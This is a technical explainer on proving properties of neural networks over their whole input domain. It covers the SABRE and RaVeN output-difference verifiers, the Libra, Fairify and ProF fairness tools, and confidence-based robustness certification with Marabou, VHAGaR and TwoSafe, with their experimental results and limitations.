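The parallelogram around the two triangles adds a lot of slack. Branch and bound can remove this slack by treating positive and negative d as separate cases. Each case then needs only one triangle, which a linear program can represent exactly.

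In the worked example, splitting on the signs of the two hidden differences is enough to get the exact answer. If a rises and b falls, the first hidden ReLU rises by no more than a does, and the second falls by no more than b does. The output therefore rises by at most the change in a − b, which is 0.2. In the other three cases, it rises by at most 0.15. Swapping the two inputs gives the same limits for a fall.

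A few months after the original method, the same group published GROCET, a tool that uses this idea (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training*). GROCET replaces the many small optimisation problems with linear bounds that it carries backwards from the output to the input, which graphics processors can do quickly. On the 1,416-neuron digit network, it lowered the proved bounds from 0.578 and 0.572 to 0.446 and 0.398, and took 18 minutes instead of almost five hours. On the 5,824-neuron network, it lowered the bounds by only about 7%, to 1.412 and 1.106.

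GROCET and the original method both gave sound bounds for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs of objects, but the bounds were too loose to be useful. With δ = 0.001, the attack changed the scores by about 0.8 to 1.1. GROCET's bounds were 261 for the smaller network and around 850 for the larger one, which has 10,816 neurons and took 28 hours to analyse. The original method's bounds were as high as 1,287. Slack from one layer widens the range of differences entering the next, which produces more slack, and these networks have six or seven layers.

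When the group added GROCET's bound to the quantity that training minimises, the bounds for the larger photograph network fell to 55.8 and 70.0, but its accuracy on test images also fell, from 75.6% to 69.4%.

GROCET's basic bounds depend only on δ and the weights, not on where in the domain the two inputs lie, so they have to allow for combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that no input produces. RaVeN, a verifier that Banerjee, Xu and Singh published in 2024, also analyzes each copy of the network. As Fukuda and colleagues describe it, RaVeN checks the range of each neuron in both copies before using the parallelogram from the interleaving method. If a ReLU must be inactive in both copies, the difference after it is exactly 0, and if it must be active in both, the difference passes through unchanged. RaVeN does no splitting, so it cannot continue when its bounds are too loose.

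### SABRE

Fukuda and colleagues added the splitting in SABRE, a verifier published in August 2026. SABRE runs RaVeN first. If RaVeN's bounds are too loose and its suspected counterexample isn't real, SABRE picks a neuron, splits the problem into two cases according to which copy has the larger value at that neuron, and repeats the process on each case.

The choice of which neuron to split strongly affects how many problems the verifier can solve. SABRE solved 204 problems that RaVeN could not, compared with 116 when it chose splits at random. To choose a neuron, SABRE uses the linear program's dual, a companion problem that also bounds the output difference. The dual is a sum with separate terms for each neuron, so the verifier can estimate with little computation how much each possible split would tighten the bound.

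The tests covered 817 problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. The table also includes the better of two variants that split in the usual way, on whether a single ReLU is active.

| Dataset | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by usual splitting | Unsolved by RaVeN and SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 | 121 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 | 71 |
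| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 | 125 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 | 75 |

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 of the 817 problems, or 39%. Splitting on differences did much better than the usual splitting on the aircraft networks and both digit networks, but worse overall on CIFAR-10, where the result depended on δ. The usual splitting solved 16 more problems at δ = 1/256 and 4 more at δ = 3/256, while SABRE solved 5 more and 8 more. Fukuda and colleagues attribute this to the large number of undetermined ReLUs in the CIFAR-10 network. When δ is small, the differences between the copies are also small, and splitting one of them tightens the bound only a little.

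Another experiment shows how quickly the problem grows as more inputs are allowed to change. The two copies of one digit network have 2,068 ReLUs between them. On average, about 17 of these were undetermined when an eighth of the pixels could vary, and about 406 when all the pixels could. SABRE solved 41 of 45 problems in the first setting and 24 of 45 in the second.

These problems are also less global than their name suggests. For the aircraft networks, the input domain comes from the operating ranges in the original benchmark. For all the image networks, it is a small box around one chosen image, in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 12/256. SABRE compares pairs of images inside that box. This is a stronger requirement than comparing every image with the one at the centre, but it does not cover images outside the box. The digit results from 2022 cover a far larger set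 of inputs, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

SABRE is also incomplete, and a network with a single input between −1 and 1 shows why. It computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x, so with δ = 0.1 its output never changes by more than 0.1. If the input rises by 0.1, the first ReLU rises and the second falls, each by between 0 and 0.1. If both moved by the full 0.1, the output would rise by 0.2, but this can't happen because the two ReLUs are never active for the same input. A verifier that splits only on differences can't rule it out, because the signs of both differences are already fixed and there is nothing left to split. It could never prove a limit of 0.15, whereas splitting on whether each ReLU is active would prove it in a few cases.

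Fukuda and colleagues accept this because a hard problem usually has more differences than a verifier can split in the time available. A verifier could use both kinds of split, but it would need a rule for when to switch, which they leave to future work.

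## How can a network be proved fair for every possible applicant?

A bound on output change applies to inputs that are close together, but fairness often requires comparing inputs that are far apart, such as two loan applications that are identical except that one applicant is 25 and the other is 70. A network is causally fair if changing only a sensitive attribute, such as age or race, never changes the predicted class. This must hold for every value of that attribute and every combination of the other inputs, including combinations that no real applicant has.

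A useful classifier can meet this requirement, unlike the rule that nearby inputs always get the same class, because the requirement covers only changes to the sensitive attribute. For example, a network that decides on income alone is causally fair with respect to age, but it can still approve some applicants and reject others.

Causal fairness is stricter than group fairness, which compares approval rates between groups. A lender that approves 40% of men and 40% of women satisfies group fairness, but it violates causal fairness if changing the gender on some applications would reverse the decision.

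In *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019) presented Libra, a tool that checks causal fairness over a whole input domain. They report that earlier work with definite guarantees, which concerned other fairness criteria, had handled only networks with at most two hidden neurons. Boetius and Leue base their case for guarantees over all inputs partly on such work.

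### Working backwards from the decision

The example in the Libra paper is a small network that approves or denies credit requests. Its two inputs are the requested amount and the applicant's age, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It has two hidden layers with two ReLUs per layer, and one output for each decision.

In principle, a verifier could start from each decision and work backwards to find all the inputs that lead to it. Suppose it finds that the network denies requests above €10,000 from people over 60 and approves everything else. The verifier then removes age from both sets of inputs, which leaves amounts above €10,000 for denials and all amounts for approvals. These sets overlap above €10,000, so two people can ask for the same amount in that range and get different answers because of their ages. If the sets did not overlap, the network would be causally fair. This method needs only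 one copy of the network, because comparing the two sets of amounts replaces the two-copy encoding.

Working backwards exactly takes a lot of computation because each ReLU can be active or inactive, so even four ReLUs give 16 combinations. Many of these never occur for any input, but the backward pass can't identify them.

Libra therefore starts with a forward pass, which takes little compute. For a given region of the input domain, it over-approximates the values that each neuron can take and records which ReLUs are always active or always inactive there. Urban and colleagues call this partial record an abstract activation pattern. If the forward pass shows that the network can reach only one class in the region, the region is fair and needs no further analysis. If at most U ReLUs remain undetermined, Libra passes the region to the backward analysis. Otherwise it cuts the region in half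 and repeats the forward pass on each half. Once a side of the region has shrunk to a minimum length L, Libra stops cutting and sets the region aside without deciding whether it is fair.

Libra never splits the input space along the sensitive input. When that input is age, every region has to contain all ages so that the analysis can compare a 25-year-old with a 70-year-old.

In the credit example, U is 2 and L is 0.25. Over the whole domain, all four ReLUs are undetermined, so Libra splits the domain at an amount of 0.5. In the lower half, three ReLUs are always active and one is undetermined, which is within the limit U. In the upper half, all four are still undetermined, so Libra splits it again at 0.75. Between 0.5 and 0.75, two ReLUs are always active, which leaves two undetermined and just meets the limit. Between 0.75 and 1, too many remain undetermined, and the region is already at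 the minimum width, L. Libra excludes it and analyses the remaining 75% of the domain.

Three ReLUs have a fixed state in the lowest region, including the two that are fixed in the middle region, so Libra groups the two regions and runs one backward analysis for both. This leaves two ReLUs open, which gives four combinations of ReLU states instead of 16. The analysis represents the inputs that lead to each decision as a collection of polyhedra, one for each combination, so it loses no precision.

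Libra proves that the network is fair for amounts up to 0.54, which is 54% of the domain, and finds that it is biased from 0.54 to 0.75, another 21%. The remaining 25% is undecided. These percentages treat all amounts as equally common. A user who knows how common each amount is can supply that distribution to get weighted percentages.

### What the two budgets buy

One neuron in the example shows why Libra needs both limits. Its input is −0.31 × amount + 0.99 × age − 0.63, which is negative for the youngest applicants and positive for the oldest, whatever the amount. Splitting the range of amounts into smaller pieces therefore never determines whether the ReLU is active. With U at 0 and no minimum length, Libra could keep splitting forever.

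A larger U sends more regions to the backward pass, but each one takes longer to analyze. A smaller L allows more cuts. Urban and colleagues varied both on a network with 20 hidden neurons, trained on Japanese credit records. With L at 0.5 and U at 4, Libra covered 70% of the domain in about three minutes. Raising U to 10 increased coverage to 97% but took 44 minutes. With U still at 4 and L lowered to 0.25, Libra covered 98% in 14 minutes, and with no lower limit on L, it covered the whole domain in 17 minutes.

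Coverage also depends on the precision of the forward pass. The figures above use DeepPoly, which bounds each neuron with linear functions of earlier ones. When Libra recorded only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, the setting that requires the least computation covered 15% of the domain instead of 70%.

Groups of regions don't depend on one another, so Libra can analyse them at the same time on separate processors. The paper's title calls this "perfectly parallel". Cutting the number of processor cores from 12 to 4 made the analysis 1.6 to 2.6 times slower on average, depending on the forward pass.

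### A test with planted bias

To test whether Libra detects real bias, Urban and colleagues needed networks whose bias they roughly knew in advance. They used German Credit, a dataset of people labeled as good or bad credit risks, with age as the sensitive attribute.

They first made a version of the data in which age has no effect. They kept only the people of the most common age and copied each of them once for every other age, leaving the rating unchanged. For a second version, they gave bad ratings to randomly chosen people aged 60 or over who had asked for more than €1,000, until 20% of the records had a counterpart that differed only in age and rating.

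They trained eight networks on each version, each with 17 inputs and 20 hidden neurons. Median accuracy was 71% on the fair data and 65% on the biased data. They set L to 0 so that Libra would cover the whole domain, and gave each network the smallest U that avoided endless splitting.

The table shows the median share of the domain on which a network's answer depends on age. Loans of up to €1,000 make up 4% of the domain, so the last column gives each figure as a share of the loans it concerns. Urban and colleagues calculated these shares for the fair data, and the same division gives the shares for the biased data.

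| Loan size | Training data | Biased share of whole domain | Biased share of loans of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to €1,000 | Fair | 0.19% | 4.8% |
| Up to €1,000 | Biased | 0.45% | 11% |
| Over €1,000 | Fair | 6.72% | 7% |
| Over €1,000 | Biased | 23.41% | 24% |

Libra detected the planted bias. For large loans, the networks trained on biased data depend on age more than three times as often. Urban and colleagues conclude that there is little bias for small loans, as they intended. But in the rescaled figures, the biased share of small loans also more than doubled, even though the planted bias concerned only large loans. So the networks probably did not learn a sharp boundary at €1,000.

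None of the 16 networks was fair. Even in networks trained on data without any age effect, age could change the answer for large loans in 2.2% to 15% of the domain. The backward pass is exact, so these are not false alarms. The percentages are slightly too high, because Libra measures a biased region by drawing a box around it. Urban and colleagues attribute the bias to the training process. Training data cover only a small part of the domain, and elsewhere nothing stops a network from responding to age.

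So in this experiment Libra measured bias over the whole domain but did not prove any network free of it. The measurement is still a global result because it covers every possible applicant. Testing sample records could show that a network treats some people unfairly, but not that it treats everyone outside certain regions fairly.

A second experiment tested narrower queries on COMPAS, a dataset of scores that rate how likely defendants are to reoffend. One was whether race affects the score for people under 25. The median biased share was 0.32% of the domain for networks trained on fair data and 0.99% for networks trained on data with planted racial bias. Another was whether the number of prior offences affects the score of white defendants. It did on about 18% of the relevant inputs for the first group of networks and 25% for the second, which is hardly a defect, since one would expect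 prior offences to affect such a score. Libra determines where a classifier depends on an input, but people have to judge whether it should. The slowest of these analyses took almost 71 hours, again for networks with 20 hidden neurons.

### How much of the domain can Libra cover?

Urban and colleagues tested larger networks on Adult Census, a set of US census records. The networks use 23 inputs to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and all were trained on data in which gender has no effect. Here L was 0.25, U was a tenth of the number of hidden neurons, and the time limit was 13 hours.

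The next table shows Libra's coverage, meaning the share of the domain on which it reached a verdict, when it used the forward pass that generally worked best. Each column after the first two gives results for a smaller group of people.

| Hidden neurons | Everyone | Aged up to 53.5 (50% of domain) | Also white (8.3%) | Also privately employed (1.0%) | Also single and in a blue-collar job (0.009%) |
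|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80 | 61.4% | 76.6% | 95.5% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 320 | 24.3% | 46.1% | 88.3% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 1,280 | timeout | timeout | timeout | 98.7% | 99.9% |

When Libra analysed the whole domain, its coverage fell from almost all of the domain for a 20-neuron network to a quarter for a 320-neuron network, and it produced no result within 13 hours for a 1,280-neuron network. For the smallest groups, network size made almost no difference to coverage. Urban and colleagues conclude that the size of the analysed domain affects performance more than network size does.

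The type of verdict changes along with the coverage. Libra completed 15,445 regions for the 20-neuron network and needed the exact backward pass for 3,481 of them. It needed that pass for 102 of 5,156 regions for the 80-neuron network, and for none of the 2,436 regions for the 320-neuron network. In all the other regions, the forward pass already showed that only one class was reachable. For the largest network with a result, the 24.3% of the input space that Libra covered is therefore proved fair, but only because the network gives everyone in each of those regions the same answer.

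This also explains part of the finding about domain size. In the two smallest groups in the table, Libra didn't need the backward pass for any network with 80 or more neurons. A large network is easy to certify in regions where its answer never changes. The hard cases lie near the decision boundary, where changing an applicant's gender could change the result, and the uncovered 1% or 2% of a small group may well contain that boundary.

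For the 20- and 80-neuron networks, coverage includes both biased and fair regions, so 99.9% is not the share that Libra proved fair. Urban and colleagues do not report the two shares separately.

A limit of a few dozen neurons would matter less if small networks were good enough for the task. Urban and colleagues tried networks with up to 100 layers of 100 neurons on these data and found that the larger ones were no more accurate, and sometimes much less so. The networks that Biswas and Rajan (2022) collected in *Fairify* also support this. They gathered 25 for three datasets, mostly from Kaggle, a website for sharing data and models. The most accurate of their 12 Adult Census networks, at 85.2%, has only 45 neurons, while one with 221 neurons reaches 84.9%. This holds for tables with a dozen or two attributes per person, but not for photographs or text.

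### Twenty-five networks and no proof of fairness

Biswas and Rajan's verifier, Fairify, uses the two-copy encoding. It uses Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver, to find two applicants who differ in the sensitive attribute, match in everything else and get different classes, or to show that no such pair exists. On its own, Z3 reached an answer for only one of the 25 networks within 30 hours.

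Fairify makes the problem smaller by dividing the domain into boxes and removing, in each box, the neurons that can never be active there, since a neuron that always outputs 0 has no effect. To find them, it first computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. If those limits don't show whether a neuron can be active, it runs the solver on that neuron alone, using only the limits of the previous layer. This pruning is sound, so a proof about the smaller network is also a proof about the original in that box.

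If the solver still hasn't finished after 100 seconds, Fairify removes more neurons, choosing ones that stayed inactive in 1,000 simulated runs. This step is unsound because such a neuron might become active on another input. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the pruned network instead of the original, so the proof applies to the network in use.

Given 30 minutes per network, Fairify found 19 of the 25 networks unfair, proved none fair, and left six undecided. The 19 refutations hold despite the unsound pruning because each of these networks had more boxes with violations than boxes settled by unsound pruning, so at least one violation in each applies to the original network.

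Refuting fairness takes much less work than proving it, because one pair of applicants in one box is enough to refute it, while a proof must cover every box. For the Adult Census networks, Fairify divided the domain into 16,000 boxes and got through at most 4.6% of them in the time allowed. It settled every box for three smaller problems. In one of these, a German Credit network with 24 neurons, Fairify reported the network fair in 199 of 201 boxes and found violations in the other two.

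Five of the 25 networks came from Urban and colleagues' experiments and have between 10 and 45 neurons. Libra had covered between 37% and 100% of the domain for networks of these sizes, whereas Fairify covered less than 5%. These results are not directly comparable, because Libra had up to 13 hours and 12 processor cores, Fairify had half an hour and four cores, and the two tools checked different attributes. Fairify returns a concrete pair of applicants for each violation, while Libra returns a map of the regions where bias occurs.

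A later verifier, FairQuant, combines the two aims. According to *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), it starts with an over-approximation, refines it where necessary, and measures what proportion of the inputs is certifiably fair or unfair. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) notes that such methods still leave some of the input domain undecided.

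Fairify also accepts a relaxed query, in which the two applicants may differ slightly in another attribute. Biswas and Rajan give the example of ages up to five years apart. If race is the sensitive attribute, a network can pass this query over a whole domain only if age never affects its decisions. The chain argument against "nearby inputs, same class" applies again, because steps of up to five years, alternating between two races, link every age to every other.

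### Why not simply withhold the attribute?

A much easier way to make a network causally fair is to leave gender out of its inputs. Changing an applicant's gender then can't change the answer, so the property holds for every applicant and no verifier is needed. One can also make a finished network causally fair by giving it the same gender for every applicant, regardless of their actual gender. This would work for all 19 networks that Fairify refuted, though it might make them less accurate.

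Urban and colleagues give three reasons why withholding an attribute is not enough. The first is that a network can use other inputs as stand-ins. A credit network that is not given an applicant's race may still learn to use the postcode, because people of different races often live in different areas. First names can likewise stand in for gender.

This is a good argument against withholding the attribute, but it applies equally to a proof of causal fairness. The proof compares an applicant with a counterpart of another race who has the same postcode. A network that rejects everyone from certain postcodes therefore passes the check, regardless of the racial makeup of those postcodes. Urban and colleagues reply that the user can declare the postcode sensitive, and Libra will then report where decisions depend on it, but someone first has to suspect the postcode. And if decisions must never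 depend on the postcode, a developer can again ensure this by leaving it out of the inputs.

Proxies often work in combination. Postcode, occupation and school might together predict race well even if each predicts it poorly. Declaring all of them sensitive would rule out every use of them, including legitimate ones. Deciding which uses are legitimate takes knowledge of how the attributes influence one another, which the network's weights do not contain. Urban and colleagues mention that a causal model, an explicit account of these influences, could guide the choice of sensitive inputs.

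Their second reason is that training data may contain few people from some groups. If few women appear in the data, a credit network is likely to make more mistakes about women. Causal fairness doesn't address this either, since it compares the network's outputs with one another, not with the correct ones.

The third reason is the strongest one for using a verifier. Sometimes a network should use an attribute for some people and not for others. Urban and colleagues describe a lender that wants age to count only above a certain threshold, where larger loans become harder to get. The network then needs age as an input, so its list of inputs doesn't show whether age plays a role below the threshold. Libra can check that part of the domain and confirm that it doesn't.

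### Training a network to be fair

Verification does not fix an unfair network. CertiFair, a framework that Haitham Khedr and Yasser Shoukry published in 2022, combines a verifier for fairness over the whole domain with a training method that penalises different answers for similar people.

Zhang and Sun propose a training method that would make later verification unnecessary. They start with a fair network and try to keep it fair while it learns. A fair starting point is easy to find, because an untrained network with all its weights close to zero gives almost everyone the same answer.

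Fairify proved all six untrained starting networks fair over the whole domain, taking between 2 and 38 minutes for each. The Adult Census network took the longest, with its domain divided into 16,000 boxes. On a trained Adult Census network, Fairify spent 178 minutes on just 21 of the 16,000 boxes, found violations in 15 and could not decide the other six. The untrained network classified 75.4% of people correctly, which is roughly what a classifier would score by predicting a low income for everyone.

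During training, the method uses randomised response, a survey technique for delicate subjects in which people sometimes give a random answer instead of a true one. The algorithm sometimes replaces a person's sensitive attribute with a random value before it updates the weights. Zhang and Sun choose the probability of replacement so that the effects of the different values on certain weights cancel out on average. They argue that such an update can't make a fair network unfair, and that the finished network is therefore fair for every possible input.

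The argument has gaps that matter for a claim about every input. The theorem about a single update shows only that the new network "is expected to be individually fair", meaning on average over random choices. Any particular training run can deviate from that average, and small deviations can add up over thousands of updates. The proof also uses a linear approximation that is accurate only for very small steps. It assumes that the network's outputs are exactly equal for all values of the sensitive attribute at the start, whereas Fairify checks only that the predicted class is the same.

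Zhang and Sun tested the trained networks by changing the sensitive attribute of each person in the test data and checking whether the prediction changed. They did not run Fairify, which would have been the natural check. They found no violations in nine combinations of dataset and attribute. Ordinary training did much worse. On a dataset about law students, changing the gender changed the prediction for 74% of the people in the test data. Their training method lowered average accuracy only slightly, from 80.8% to 80.2%, although on COMPAS it fell from 72.5% to 67.8%.

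So the method trains networks that look fair on test data, but the proofs over the whole domain cover only the untrained ones. Zhang and Sun also did not compare their method with withholding the attribute. Withholding it would also have scored 100% for fairness, which can be proved without a theorem, so the useful comparison would have been which approach loses less accuracy.

### Repairing a network that is already unfair

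ProF, a method by Ma and colleagues, changes the weights of trained networks with known bias. The networks come from the work on Fairify and FairQuant. ProF uses 100 people from the training data and considers a neighbourhood around each one, made up of all inputs that differ from that person only in the sensitive attribute.

In the first stage, ProF over-approximates the range of values that the last hidden layer can produce for inputs in each neighbourhood. It then adjusts the earlier layers to shrink those ranges, so that the network represents a person in nearly the same way whatever their age or race. It also penalises wrong answers on a few hundred training examples, which preserves accuracy.

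The second stage changes only the weights of the output layer. ProF represents the reachable values on each neighbourhood with linear constraints and uses an optimiser to find the smallest change to these weights that puts each neighbourhood entirely on one side of the decision. Any solution comes with a proof that the repaired network is fair on all 100 neighbourhoods. The whole procedure took 18 seconds on average.

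The word "provable" in the title applies only to these neighbourhoods. When the attribute is gender, with two values, each neighbourhood contains one person and one counterpart, so the proof is a collection of local proofs that covers about 200 inputs.

Ma and colleagues estimated ProF's effect on other inputs by sampling, using nine combinations of dataset and attribute. On the full datasets, the average share of people whose answer depends on the attribute fell from 10.56% to 0.43%, a relative reduction of 95.93%. Among 100,000 random inputs from the whole domain, it fell from 4.79% to 0.33%, a relative reduction of 93.16%. The best of the three rival methods achieved reductions of about 71% and 73%. ProF lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on average.

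Uniform sampling can miss violations that a directed search would find, so Ma and colleagues also ran four testing tools that look for unfair treatment near the decision boundary. On average, the tools found between 5% and 16% as many violations in the repaired networks as before the repair. Most of the repaired networks are therefore still not causally fair.

The repaired German Credit networks are an exception, as neither the random samples nor the four tools found any violations. This makes them promising candidates for a proof of fairness, though it is not itself a proof. Fairify had also settled every box for two small German Credit networks, so a verifier might be able to decide whether the repair worked for every possible applicant.

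## Can a classifier be proved to keep its confident answers under small changes?

No useful classifier on a box can give all nearby inputs the same class, but it may be able to keep the answers in which it is confident. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues turned this idea into a property with an input tolerance δ and a confidence threshold κ:

for all inputs x and x′ in the domain, if x′ is within δ of x and the confidence on x is above κ, then x and x′ get the same class.

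Only x has to be confident. The classifier may be unsure about x′, but it must still give x′ the same class.

In a simple example, a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and two classes whose scores differ by 8(x − 0.5). It chooses one class below 0.5 and the other above. With two classes, softmax turns a score gap g into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−|g|)), so the confidence rises from 0.5 at the boundary to 0.98 at either end. If an input can change by at most δ = 0.1, only inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 can cross the boundary. The confidence there is at most 0.69, so the property holds for a confidence threshold of κ = 0.69 and fails for any lower threshold. At κ = 0.69, the property exempts the middle 20% of the domain.

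The chain argument against "nearby inputs, same class" doesn't apply here, because a chain from one class to the other passes through low-confidence inputs, where the class may change. When two classes tie for first place, neither can have a probability above 0.5, so a confidence threshold of 0.5 or more excludes the boundary from the requirement. Confident inputs of different classes must still be more than 2δ apart. Otherwise, the point halfway between them would lie within δ of both and would need both classes.

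### Replacing softmax with straight lines

Athavale and colleagues use Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. It accepts linear constraints, ReLUs and maximum functions, but not the exponentials in softmax.

The confidence depends mostly on the winning class's lead g over the runner-up. If every class below the runner-up is far behind, the confidence is close to 1/(1 + e^(−g)). If all n − 1 other classes tie for second, it is 1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−g)). The true confidence lies between these two values. Both are sigmoid functions of g, and the method replaces the sigmoid with 35 straight segments that stay within 0.005 of it.

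The method uses the lower limit, so it can underestimate the confidence. Apart from the small error of the segments, the largest possible underestimate is

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)².

The formula gives zero for two classes and about 0.17 for three. To certify a threshold κ for a three-class network, a user must therefore run the query at κ − 0.17. The soundness proof also requires the estimated confidence to be above 0.5, so the lowest threshold the method can certify for three classes is about 0.67. For ten classes, the formula gives 0.5, so no threshold below 1 works. Athavale and colleagues say the method can handle only networks with two to five outputs.

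This restriction comes from subtracting the worst-case error everywhere, even though the error is largest when the lead is small and almost disappears at high confidence. With three classes, a true confidence above 0.999 guarantees that the lower limit is above 0.998, so a correction of 0.001 would be enough at that level.

### What Marabou proved

The proof uses the two-copy encoding, with one query for each class. In the query for class i, the two inputs differ by at most δ, the first copy chooses class i with confidence above κ, and the second copy chooses another class. If Marabou shows that none of these queries has a solution, the property holds.

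A binary search then finds the lowest threshold that works. It starts at κ = 0.5, moves to 0.75 if Marabou finds a counterexample, and continues halving the remaining range until it has located the threshold to the nearest 0.05.

Athavale and colleagues trained four networks, each with at most 50 neurons, on the German Credit, Adult Census and COMPAS datasets and on law student records. Larger networks were no more accurate on these data.

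| Network | Classes | Accuracy | Threshold reported as sufficient | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 2 | 71% | 0.75 | 45 s for the whole search |
| Adult Census | 2 | 77% | just above 0.5 | at most 50 s per query |
| Law students | 2 | 94% | just above 0.5 | at most 50 s per query |
| COMPAS | 3 | 74% | just above 0.5 | at most 50 s per query |

The COMPAS figure should be about 0.67, because the method's error bound means that a query at 0.5 can't prove anything lower for three classes.

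The thresholds just above 0.5, which look like the strongest results, may reflect the particular networks tested more than robustness. With two classes, confidence is never below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 exempts only exact ties, and the chain argument applies almost unchanged. Either the numerical inputs never change the class, or a step of δ hardly changes the scores. The Adult Census network's accuracy fits this explanation, since predicting a low income for everyone is already about 75% accurate.

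The fairness version of the property compares two inputs that differ in a sensitive attribute and match, within the tolerance, in everything else. Marabou proved the German Credit network fair at κ = 0.5 for gender in 10 seconds and for age in 11 seconds. Since this network has two classes, the threshold again excludes almost no inputs. If the other attributes match exactly, this proves ordinary causal fairness for a trained network, which Fairify did not do for any of its 25 networks, though the network here is much smaller than most of those.

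The COMPAS network did worse. For gender, Marabou found counterexamples at every confidence level tested. For ethnicity, it found them at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99 within half a minute, but took almost three hours to prove the network fair above 0.999. When Athavale and colleagues ran the actual network on a counterexample, its confidence was 0.969. So changing a defendant's ethnicity can change an answer the network gives with 96.9% confidence. The analysis doesn't determine whether this can also happen at confidence levels between 0.969 and 0.999.

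### The smallest sufficient lead

In their verifier, VHAGaR, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure confidence without softmax, as the winning class's lead in raw score over the runner-up. For a given class and kind of image change, VHAGaR searches for the smallest lead that guarantees the change won't alter the classification. They call this the minimal globally robust bound. In the one-input example above, it is 0.8, the score gap at 0.4 and 0.6.

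VHAGaR searches the inputs that a permitted change can push into another class and finds the one whose top class has the largest lead over the others. Any input with a larger lead is safe from that change. VHAGaR works this way because an optimiser can't search directly for a lead that works for every input. The search is a mixed-integer program over two copies of the network, with a 0–1 variable for every ReLU in each copy. The optimiser narrows the gap between an upper and a lower bound on the largest lead, so a user can stop it at any time and still have a sound result.

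VHAGaR shrinks the problem by working out how the two copies of the network depend on each other. Suppose the change blackens one pixel of a 4 by 4 image, and the first layer has four ReLUs that each take input from part of the image. Three of them don't use that pixel, so each has the same value in both copies and needs only one 0–1 variable instead of two. The fourth gives the pixel a positive weight, so its value cannot rise. In the next layer, if nothing else changes, a neuron that gives this ReLU a positive weight cannot rise either, and one that gives it a negative weight cannot fall. Each of these facts rules out many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. When these rules don't determine how a neuron's values in the two copies compare, VHAGaR can solve a small optimisation problem to find out.

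VHAGaR uses attacks to find the lower limit. It starts from up to 10,000 images with a wide range of leads and alters the images themselves as well as the changes applied to them. It tries to increase each image's lead while keeping its changed version in the wrong class. Every success is a real counterexample, so the optimiser can ignore all smaller leads. VHAGaR also records which ReLUs are consistently active or inactive in at least 95% of the successes and gives the optimiser these states as a starting guess.

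For one convolutional digit classifier and a blackened 3 by 3 square, VHAGaR found the exact bound in under a minute. Without the dependencies or the attack, the optimiser had only narrowed the bound to between 4% and 24% of the maximum lead after three hours. The version with dependencies but no attack was just as fast as the full method, so most of the improvement came from the dependencies. On average, the full method was 79 times as fast as the plain program and 1.7 times as fast as the version without the attack.

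### Which image changes are hardest to withstand?

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons, with a three-hour limit for each pair of classes. The table gives the smallest sufficient lead as a percentage of the largest lead that any input can produce, averaged over the class pairs. A range means that the optimiser's lower and upper bounds had not met within the time limit. The last row gives the largest lead of any image in the dataset, on the same scale.

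| Permitted change | Digits, 2,077 neurons | Digits, 550 neurons | Clothing, 550 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by up to 0.05 | 25% | 23–44% | 30–59% |
| Brightness raised by up to 0.1 | 9–13% | 15–22% | 17–52% |
| 5 by 5 square in a corner blackened | 2% | 9% | 17% |
| 3 by 3 square near the centre changed freely | 13% | 13% | 11% |
| 9 by 9 square near the centre changed freely | 61% | 36% | 52–53% |
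| Rotation by 10 degrees | 79% | 80–81% | 89% |
| Shift by 1 to 3 pixels in each direction | 99% | 93% | 92–94% |
| Most confident image in the dataset | 42% | 30% | 46% |

VHAGaR determined the bound to within one percentage point for 37 of the 50 combinations of network and change listed in the paper. The widest gaps occur for changes that affect every pixel, where few neurons keep the same value in both copies of the network.

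Marabou did far worse on the same problems. It usually ran for the full three hours, and its upper limits were above 100% of the maximum lead, so they excluded nothing.

The bounds also show which mistakes are easiest to cause. Blackening a 5 by 5 square near the centre of an image never changes the 550-neuron digit network's answer from 5 to 4 if the lead for 5 is above 2, but ruling out a change from 5 to 0 requires a lead of 13.

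Rotations and shifts that people barely notice require large confidence leads because a proof over the whole domain must also cover images that look like noise. Moving a fine pattern of alternating dark and light pixels by one pixel, for example, can reverse it completely. The tests on real images support this explanation. Among the 70,000 images in the digit dataset, those that a 10-degree rotation could push into another class on the 2,077-neuron network had leads of at most about 15% of the maximum. Covering every possible image raises the required lead to 79%.

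### Zonotopes that follow a pair of inputs

In June 2026, Athavale and colleagues presented TwoSafe, a faster verifier for the softmax version of the property. It encloses the network's possible values in zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding several fixed directions, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1.

The difficulty is to describe all pairs of nearby inputs in this form. If the two inputs have separate coefficients, they can be anywhere in the domain and needn't be close. If the second input is the first plus a small shift, it can leave the domain. TwoSafe combines a shared coefficient with two separate ones. For an input between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.1, the pair is

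x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

where a, b and c each lie between −1 and 1. The coefficient a moves both inputs together, and b and c move them separately by a little. The difference is 0.05(b − c), which never exceeds 0.1 in size. Athavale and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that this form describes exactly the permitted pairs. They call it a differential halo zonotope, because the separate coefficients create a small halo of points around each shared position.

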